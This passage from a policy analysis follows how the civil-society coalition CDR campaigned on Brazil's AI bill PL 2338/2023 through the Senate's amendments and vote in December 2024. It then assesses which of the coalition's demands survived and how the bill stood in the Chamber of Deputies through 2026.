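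The objection about cost was harder to dismiss. Jean Paul Neumann of Assespro, a federation of IT companies with about 3,000 members, predicted that governance could cost more than the AI project itself. Only large firms could absorb this, so the law might protect the companies that CDR distrusted. Scotti cited ITS Rio's count of at least 69 obligations in the Brazilian text against 39 in the European one. This count is a poor measure of cost, because one duty to audit a system can cost more than ten labeling duties. Costa-Ribeiro said that engineers would have to spend at least 30% of their time explaining their work, but gave no source.

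Igor Luna of the digital commerce association camara-e.net asked how many Brazilian companies developed AI, how many depended on it, and what compliance would cost them. Guedes's European percentages did not answer those questions. Luna also noted that 15 AI startups were created in Brazil the year before, compared with 45 in India and 897 in the United States. But Brazil had no AI law that year, so regulation could not explain the gap. Gomes made the same point when he asked whether leaving AI unregulated had worked.

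Some critics focused on how quickly AI changes. Wagner Meira Júnior, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, thought the text had improved a great deal since October. He still doubted a clause that, as he read it, required developers to guarantee a system for up to ten years, because some systems get a new version every day and it was unclear which version the guarantee would cover.

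### How CDR answered

In its letter, Coalizão Direitos na Rede grouped the opposing arguments under three headings, starting with innovation. The coalition denied any conflict between innovation and regulation, citing the consumer code, the data protection law and a Brazilian Academy of Sciences report that found the two compatible. It added that the bill had a chapter on innovation, with lighter duties for small firms. These points answer the claim that any regulation must stop innovation, but they don't show that the bill's particular duties were worth the burden.

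CDR's reply to calls for "more dialogue" was more awkward. It wrote that civil society had long asked for broader and more systematic debate, and that opponents now used the same words to slow the bill down while risky systems spread. In November 2023, Picolo had indeed wanted debate beyond the October hearings. Wanting different voices early and a decision later is consistent, but the earlier request left CDR in a weaker position to object when Pontes asked for more hearings in the name of participation.

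Under the last heading, "unknown technology", CDR replied that researchers had studied AI for eight decades, and that developers make choices and can choose not to release something they cannot control. But eight decades of research is a poor guide to generative systems that were barely two years old. Berti had made the point better on 2 July by limiting it to the uses listed in Articles 13 and 14. Researchers around the world had already examined how those uses affect rights, so enough was known to regulate facial recognition, for example, without knowing where AI in general was heading.

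### The "censorship bill"

The word "censorship" came up in the Senate and online. At the hearing of 1 July, Costa-Ribeiro described the rules for high-risk models as a kind of prior censorship, because developers would have to build the models in a prescribed way. He also objected to Article 12, under which a company would have to assess even a harmless program that tells cats from dogs. Guedes answered the next day that the preliminary assessment only determined a system's level of risk, and therefore which duties applied, and that it did not by itself stop anyone from developing or using AI.

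She was right about that, and assessing a cat classifier at worst wastes time. But she was unfair to small firms worried about paperwork when she added that anyone so afraid of governance duties must know they are developing technology irresponsibly.

According to Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR), posts calling PL 2338/2023 a "censorship bill" multiplied as the committee vote approached, especially on X. Some presented risk classification as part of the government's political strategy. CDR called the posts untrue and compared them with the campaign against PL 2630/2020, an earlier bill to regulate online platforms. CDR's letter includes no examples or figures, so it is hard to judge how large the campaign against PL 2338/2023 was or who ran it.

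Critics did have some basis for concern in the text, which let regulators classify further systems as high risk if they threatened "the integrity of information", the democratic process or political pluralism. Artur Romeu of Reporters Without Borders praised this wording on 2 July and rejected the idea that the bill would restrict the flow of information. High-risk status brought extra duties but did not require the removal of anyone's posts. Still, "integrity of information" is vague, and someone who distrusted the government could reasonably ask who would define it. CDR's letter did not address that narrower concern.

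### The letter, the leaflet and the demand to vote now

CDR's open letter had far more signatories than its letter of April 2023. It listed 58 organisations, including CDR itself, and 82 individuals (the organisations are numbered to 62, but four entries are blank). At least six of the organisations were CDR members, so the total overstates support from outside the coalition. Still, the list extended well beyond digital rights groups and included the landless workers' movement MST, the Brazilian press association, screenwriters, comic artists, dubbing actors, a favela advocacy group, the Workers' Party leadership in the Chamber and the Recife city council. People signed through an online form, so some institutions may not have formally endorsed the letter.

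Artists were running their own campaign. In April 2024, Pro-Música Brasil (2024) published a letter in which cultural, publishing and journalism bodies asked senators to protect copyright in the bill. The artists' cause helped broaden the coalition's support, but it was in tension with CDR's earlier position. In 2022 CDR had wanted a wider copyright exception for training AI, whereas its 2024 leaflet praised the duty to obtain artists' consent and pay them.

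The August statement from Ação Educativa brought in more groups. Its 36 organisational signatories included Oxfam Brasil, associations of trans people and farming networks, and only three of the 36 had signed CDR's letter. The signatories wanted the law to name civil society explicitly as part of both the SIA and the CRIA, and feared that the failure to vote in July had put the bill's modest provisions on participation at risk. An opinion article in Congresso em Foco, a politics news site, also urged senators to approve the bill and said Brazilians had to decide which AI they wanted.

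That phrase was close to the coalition's own slogan, #IAQueQueremos ("the AI we want"). CDR had already tried a popular format in 2023, when, according to Coalizão Direitos na Rede, it produced two *cordéis*, booklets in the style of Brazilian popular verse, on why AI regulation mattered to ordinary people. The coalition's leaflet for the new slogan, *A Inteligência Artificial já está afetando a todos*, links to a news story of 14 September 2024, so the version with that link came out after the July postponements. It groups cases of harm by the people affected. The cases include teenagers in Rio de Janeiro and Recife using AI to make fake nude pictures of classmates, and Google's search generating short biographies of election candidates after the company said it would not allow this.

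The leaflet said that an insurer's system had wrongly denied treatment to 90% of its elderly customers, but the article it linked to was about a lawsuit alleging a 90% error rate. The lawsuit's claim is much less alarming, since most customers may never have been refused treatment.

The leaflet also presented the bill more favourably than CDR's letter had. It listed the right to an explanation in Article 6 and human supervision in Article 8 as ways the 4 July text solved these problems, although CDR had asked the Senate to restore both articles, along with a third, because Gomes had weakened them. Of the letter's seven conditions, the leaflet mentioned only the ban on facial recognition, though it linked to the letter. It ended with a demand that Congress advance the bill "já" (now).

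CDR had good reasons to want both amendments and a quick vote. While the Senate waited, companies and police forces could keep using systems that the bill would restrict. Delay had not improved the text on rights either. Between 18 June and 4 July, while the committee held its extra hearings, Gomes had cut provisions that CDR valued, and further delay could easily have led to a worse draft.

But urgency also weakened the coalition's bargaining position somewhat. In the letter, CDR supported approval "provided that" the Senate made the seven changes, but did not say what it would do if senators refused. A senator who read the leaflet could conclude that CDR would back the bill anyway, and that it made more sense to offer concessions to the people still threatening to hold it up.

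## Which demands survived in the text the Senate passed?

Gomes brought the bill back to the committee with a new substitute on 28 November 2024. In *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, written for the CDR member Data Privacy Brasil, Zanatta and Rielli (2024) reported that the substitute moved away from strict duties for high-risk uses and closer to what companies wanted. They also reported that Gomes had removed two worker protections at the request of the industry confederation CNI, one on mass layoffs and one that let workers take part in algorithmic impact assessments.

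The remaining provisions on work were much weaker. Regulators and the Ministry of Labour would draft guidelines on reducing job losses, improving workplace safety, encouraging collective agreements and training workers. But AI used in hiring, promotion, dismissal and performance evaluation stayed on the high-risk list, so workers could still ask for an explanation and a human review of these decisions.

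### CDR on the defensive

CDR published an alert the next day, "Regular para promover uma IA responsável e protetiva de direitos" ("Regulating to promote responsible AI that protects rights"). Zanatta and Rielli cite it as a warning against amendments that would delete the copyright articles. In July the coalition had asked for seven improvements, but by late November it was also trying to stop senators from cutting provisions already in the bill.

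Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), dated 3 December, also supported the 28 November text despite the losses for workers. It warned that industry groups and technology companies wanted to weaken the text further by deleting the copyright chapter, exempting more of the development and prototyping stages from impact assessment, and dropping the rule on algorithms that select online content to hold people's attention.

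Paula Guedes spoke for CDR that morning at a hearing of the Senate's human rights committee. She called the latest text a "necessary minimum", according to Senado Federal's *51ª Reunião da Comissão de Direitos Humanos e Legislação Participativa* (2024). She praised its combination of risk categories and individual rights, its oversight system and its definition of indirect discrimination, taken from an inter-American convention against racism. But she said the bill had a list of rights "for now, at least", and was losing substance with each new report, mainly because of lobbying by big technology companies and industry.

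In her opening statement, Guedes did not mention facial recognition or credit scoring, the subjects of the two changes she had called most urgent in July. She also listed the protection of workers among the bill's strengths, although Gomes had just removed its firmest rules protecting them. She expected the CTIA to vote at 11 that morning, so it made sense to defend the bill, but her statement gave senators little reason to think that CDR would oppose a text without its seven conditions.

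### The last cuts

The CTIA did not vote that day. Senators had filed 47 amendments on 2 December, and the committee postponed its meeting to 5 December.

Brasil de Fato reported that CNI wanted to remove protections against risks to workers, while digital platforms and parts of the Bolsonaro-aligned right objected to imposing duties on social networks over content they recommend automatically. It said civil society groups, researchers and workers' organisations wanted a law that guaranteed rights.

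The platforms and their allies got most of what they wanted on content. Gomes took recommendation systems off the high-risk list, as Marcos Rogério and two other senators had proposed in amendments. He also deleted threats to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism from the criteria for adding high-risk uses. In Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), he explained that the entry on recommendation systems was too generic and that the bill must never affect freedom of expression.

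Gomes deleted the whole of Article 31, which would have required developers of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before selling a system, including risks to fundamental rights, the environment and information integrity. Marcos Rogério warned that the wording on information integrity could lead to a "ministry of truth", but that concern does not explain the full deletion, because Gomes could have removed the disputed words and kept the rest of the duty.

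Gomes gave an even weaker reason for rejecting an amendment on children. Senator Rogério Carvalho wanted to classify as high-risk those systems that distribute or amplify content on a large scale in services open to minors. Gomes replied that the bill already prohibited AI systems intended to produce or spread child sexual abuse material. That ban is important, but it would not stop a legal video service from repeatedly recommending harmful content to a 13-year-old.

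The two-day postponement also set the campaign back. The Senate's log shows that Gomes accepted only one more amendment between 3 and 5 December, Marcos Rogério's Amendment 157, which became Article 77. Under this article, only specific legislation may regulate the circulation of online content where this could affect freedom of expression, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend posts. Regulators therefore probably could not put recommendation systems back on the high-risk list without another law from Congress.

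Gomes refused to either weaken or strengthen the bill's provisions on work. He rejected Marcos Rogério's proposal to delete the remaining guidelines, and he also rejected amendments on work from Humberto Costa and Carvalho, both of the governing Workers' Party (PT). Costa wanted human review of algorithmic decisions about workers, citing app workers who lose their accounts without knowing why. The high-risk rules already covered some of this, but Zanatta and Rielli note that companies would apply the rights in those rules according to "the state of the art", which leaves room for argument over what they must provide.

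### The votes of 5 and 10 December

The committee approved the report on 5 December by a symbolic vote, without counting individual votes. Just before the vote, Viana said that only people who manipulate fake news fail to defend information integrity. The text had just lost most of its rules on information integrity but kept a definition of the term. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, praised Gomes for including the principle but said he wanted to reopen Amendments 153 and 157 in the full Senate.

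That reopening never came to a vote. The PT, the right-wing PL and the Progressistas each requested a separate vote on an amendment, but all three requests were withdrawn on 10 December. Gomes recommended rejecting every plenary amendment still pending. The Senate approved his substitute with one change to the wording of Article 44. Senado Federal records four senators against it (Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta), so Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) is not quite right to call the approval unanimous.

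CDR members welcomed the bill with different degrees of enthusiasm. Zanatta and Rielli had viewed the committee's text "very positively" and urged both houses to pass it. André Fernandes, the director of IP.rec, also saw advances but told Brasil de Fato before the plenary vote that it had serious gaps. He was most worried about police use of facial recognition, which he considered especially dangerous for black people and residents of poor outlying districts because the data were biased. After the vote, in Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024), Guedes described the text as a minimum and wanted the Chamber to deal with what was missing.

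### The seven conditions against the approved text

The Senate did not fully meet any of the seven conditions.

| What CDR asked for in July 2024 | What the Senate approved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "with the purpose of" from the opening of Article 13 I | Article 13 I still refers to a system's purpose | Refused |
| Prohibit manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities without requiring harm | Article 13 I still requires harm to health, safety or other fundamental rights | Refused |
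| Ban live facial recognition in policing and criminal justice, or at least suspend it until a federal law sets safeguards | Article 13 VII bans live remote biometric identification in public places but keeps four exceptions, with no moratorium | Refused |
| Restore credit scoring to the high-risk list | Article 14 does not list it | Refused |
| Prohibit the uses in Article 14 IX, X and XI | Article 14 still treats police data analysis, crime prediction and emotion recognition as high risk | Refused |
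| Give civil society an effective role in the SIA and the CRIA | The provisions on the CRIA make it a forum for cooperation that includes civil society | Partly met |
| Restore the 18 June versions of Articles 6, 8 and 17 | Article 6 gives rights to an explanation, a challenge and human review, but only for high-risk systems | Refused on Article 6 |

On the second condition, the final text may even be weaker than the July version, which covered techniques that caused harm or were likely to cause it. Zanatta and Rielli describe the final ban as covering systems that induce behaviour "in ways that harm" people. If the article follows that wording closely, a regulator might be unable to act until someone had been harmed.

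The text added some conditions on facial recognition. Police use had to be proportionate and strictly necessary, with judicial oversight, and the responsible authority had to review the algorithm's inferences. Public bodies that used biometric identification also had to carry out an impact assessment. These are real safeguards against wrongful arrest. The text also referred to the general data protection law, but that reference probably helps less than it seems to, because Brazil had no specific data protection law for public security, as Coalizão Direitos na Rede had pointed out in July.

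None of this restricted the exceptions much. Transparência Brasil, a CDR member, argued in its *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* that the exceptions covered every current use of the technology in Brazilian policing and criminal prosecution. If so, the article prohibited live facial recognition in principle without requiring any police force to stop using it.

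The Senate's text also kept the contradiction between Articles 13 and 14 over crime prediction, so police agencies could still argue that the bill allowed their software as a high-risk use.

The omission of credit scoring from the high-risk list was a clearer defeat for CDR, though not necessarily a permanent one. Gomes insisted that the list stay open so that companies with unlisted uses did not gain an unfair advantage. Regulators could therefore add credit scoring later, but they would have a new duty to justify such decisions. The open list met CDR's May request for one that regulators could extend.

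The sixth condition is hard to score because CDR never said what an effective role would involve. The CRIA could sign technical cooperation agreements with civil society, which would allow it some role. However, Gomes rejected a proposal to give employers' confederations three seats in the SIA, saying that the system coordinated public bodies and did not represent different sectors. He could have rejected a request for seats from CDR for the same reason.

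Article 6 kept its three main rights but no longer covered systems with relevant legal effects, as it had in June, unless they were high-risk. People affected by such a system would lose the right to demand an explanation if it was not on the high-risk list. Some protections from Articles 8 and 17 remained elsewhere in the text. Effective human oversight was still a general principle, and people kept the right to know when they were dealing with an AI system, whatever its level of risk.

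### What CDR managed to keep

CDR did better on the bill's broader structure, which its July letter had asked senators to preserve. The final text kept the risk categories, the ban on autonomous weapons, the liability rules and the definitions of direct and indirect discrimination. It was still very different from the Chamber's 2021 bill.

The requirement for impact assessments also survived. A company that developed or applied a high-risk system had to complete one before putting it on the market, though it could choose its own method.

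But the preliminary assessment of a system's level of risk, which comes before the impact assessment, became voluntary. Gomes told the committee that it had changed from a mandatory procedure to good practice. Two days earlier, Guedes had still described self-assessment as a duty. High-risk systems would still need a full impact assessment, but a company that skips the preliminary one may not realise this, or may skip it deliberately to avoid finding out.

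The oversight system, the SIA, stayed largely as CDR wanted. The ANPD would coordinate it, existing agencies would supervise AI in their own sectors, and a committee of scientists and other specialists would advise. On 5 December Gomes clarified that the ANPD would regulate economic activities that no existing agency covered. This answered the objection that some activities, such as recruitment, would have no regulator.

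The deletion of Article 31 left the rules for generative AI weaker than they had been in July. The text still set specific duties, including clear technical documentation, for general-purpose and generative systems that posed systemic risk. Gomes had extended these duties to generative systems at the request of Senator Alessandro Vieira, who had helped civil society speakers get into the July hearings.

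The Senate's text kept the copyright chapter despite attempts to delete it. Developers would have to publish a summary of the protected works they had used, rights holders could object to the use of their work, and companies would have to pay for that use. Research institutions, museums, libraries and schools would be exempt from these duties if they had lawful access to the works, had no commercial purpose and used no more than they needed. This exception preserved a small part of what CDR had wanted in 2022.

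### How much of this was CDR's doing?

On 5 December, Gomes named the coalition among the organisations he thanked for supporting his work and the text. The same list included the banking federation Febraban, the health confederation CNSaúde, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp, and CNI. By thanking both CDR and CNI, he was showing that he had built a consensus, so we cannot tell from the list who changed which clause. The similarities between his June text and CDR's 2023 technical note are better evidence of influence.

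CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations, says pressure from CDR and other groups led the Senate to hold hearings and consultations on a substitute bill. This is plausible, but CIVICUS is a sympathetic source, and Pacheco gave a different account of how the process began. Bioni's seat among the jurists also gave CDR's members some influence inside the process.

On copyright, artists probably mattered much more than the coalition. Gomes gave them special thanks, and Rodrigues read out the names of famous supporters, including Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque and Fernanda Torres. Pro-Música Brasil (2024) had already reported that Gomes accepted the suggestions in the creative sector's April letter. However, that letter asked for prior authorisation, while the approved text gave rights holders a power to object and a right to payment, so the artists seem to have settled for somewhat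 less than they first wanted.

Business groups also helped shape the oversight system. Zanatta and Rielli explain that companies in many industries wanted to rely on existing agencies to avoid concentrating power in a new one. CDR supported a combined system too, so it is hard to separate its influence from that of business. The federal government took part in the bargaining. Senator Chico Rodrigues praised minister Alexandre Padilha for coordinating it and said President Lula's government needed to deliver an approved bill.

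The bill lost its rules on layoffs even though CDR had an ally in the union federation CUT, which opposed Fiesp and CNI over workers' rights. The Ministry of Justice did not want what CDR was asking for on facial recognition. The coalition probably had its clearest influence on the bill's basic design and on parts of the June draft, while other groups had more influence over the final bargaining.

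### The bill in the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, and Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) made its case again there. On 7 August, CDR sent short papers to the Chamber's special committee on AI and asked for meetings. The papers included *Rol de Direitos* (2025), on the rights of affected people, and *Classificação de Riscos* (2025), on the risk categories. In September, Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) proposed new wording for the Senate's text.

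Transparência Brasil quotes the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, as calling the Senate's text "too restrictive" and arguing that limits on facial recognition would affect public security. So the exceptions that CDR had failed to remove looked likely to grow.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede also repeated its earlier complaint about procedure in an open letter published on 10 December 2025, exactly a year after the Senate's vote, and signed by 49 organisations. The coalition asked Ribeiro to release his report and give civil society time to analyse it. It wrote that Brazil could not wait any longer for rules, but it clearly wanted people outside the Chamber to be able to read the text before deputies voted on it.

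That month the government proposed a companion bill to create the SIA, the oversight system already in the Senate's text. The draft, which IAB's *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2025) reproduces, renamed the SIA the national system for the "development, regulation and governance" of AI. Deputies therefore had two texts to reconcile. In late May 2026 Jornal Empresas & Negócios reported that PL 2338/2023 had still not returned to the Chamber's agenda.
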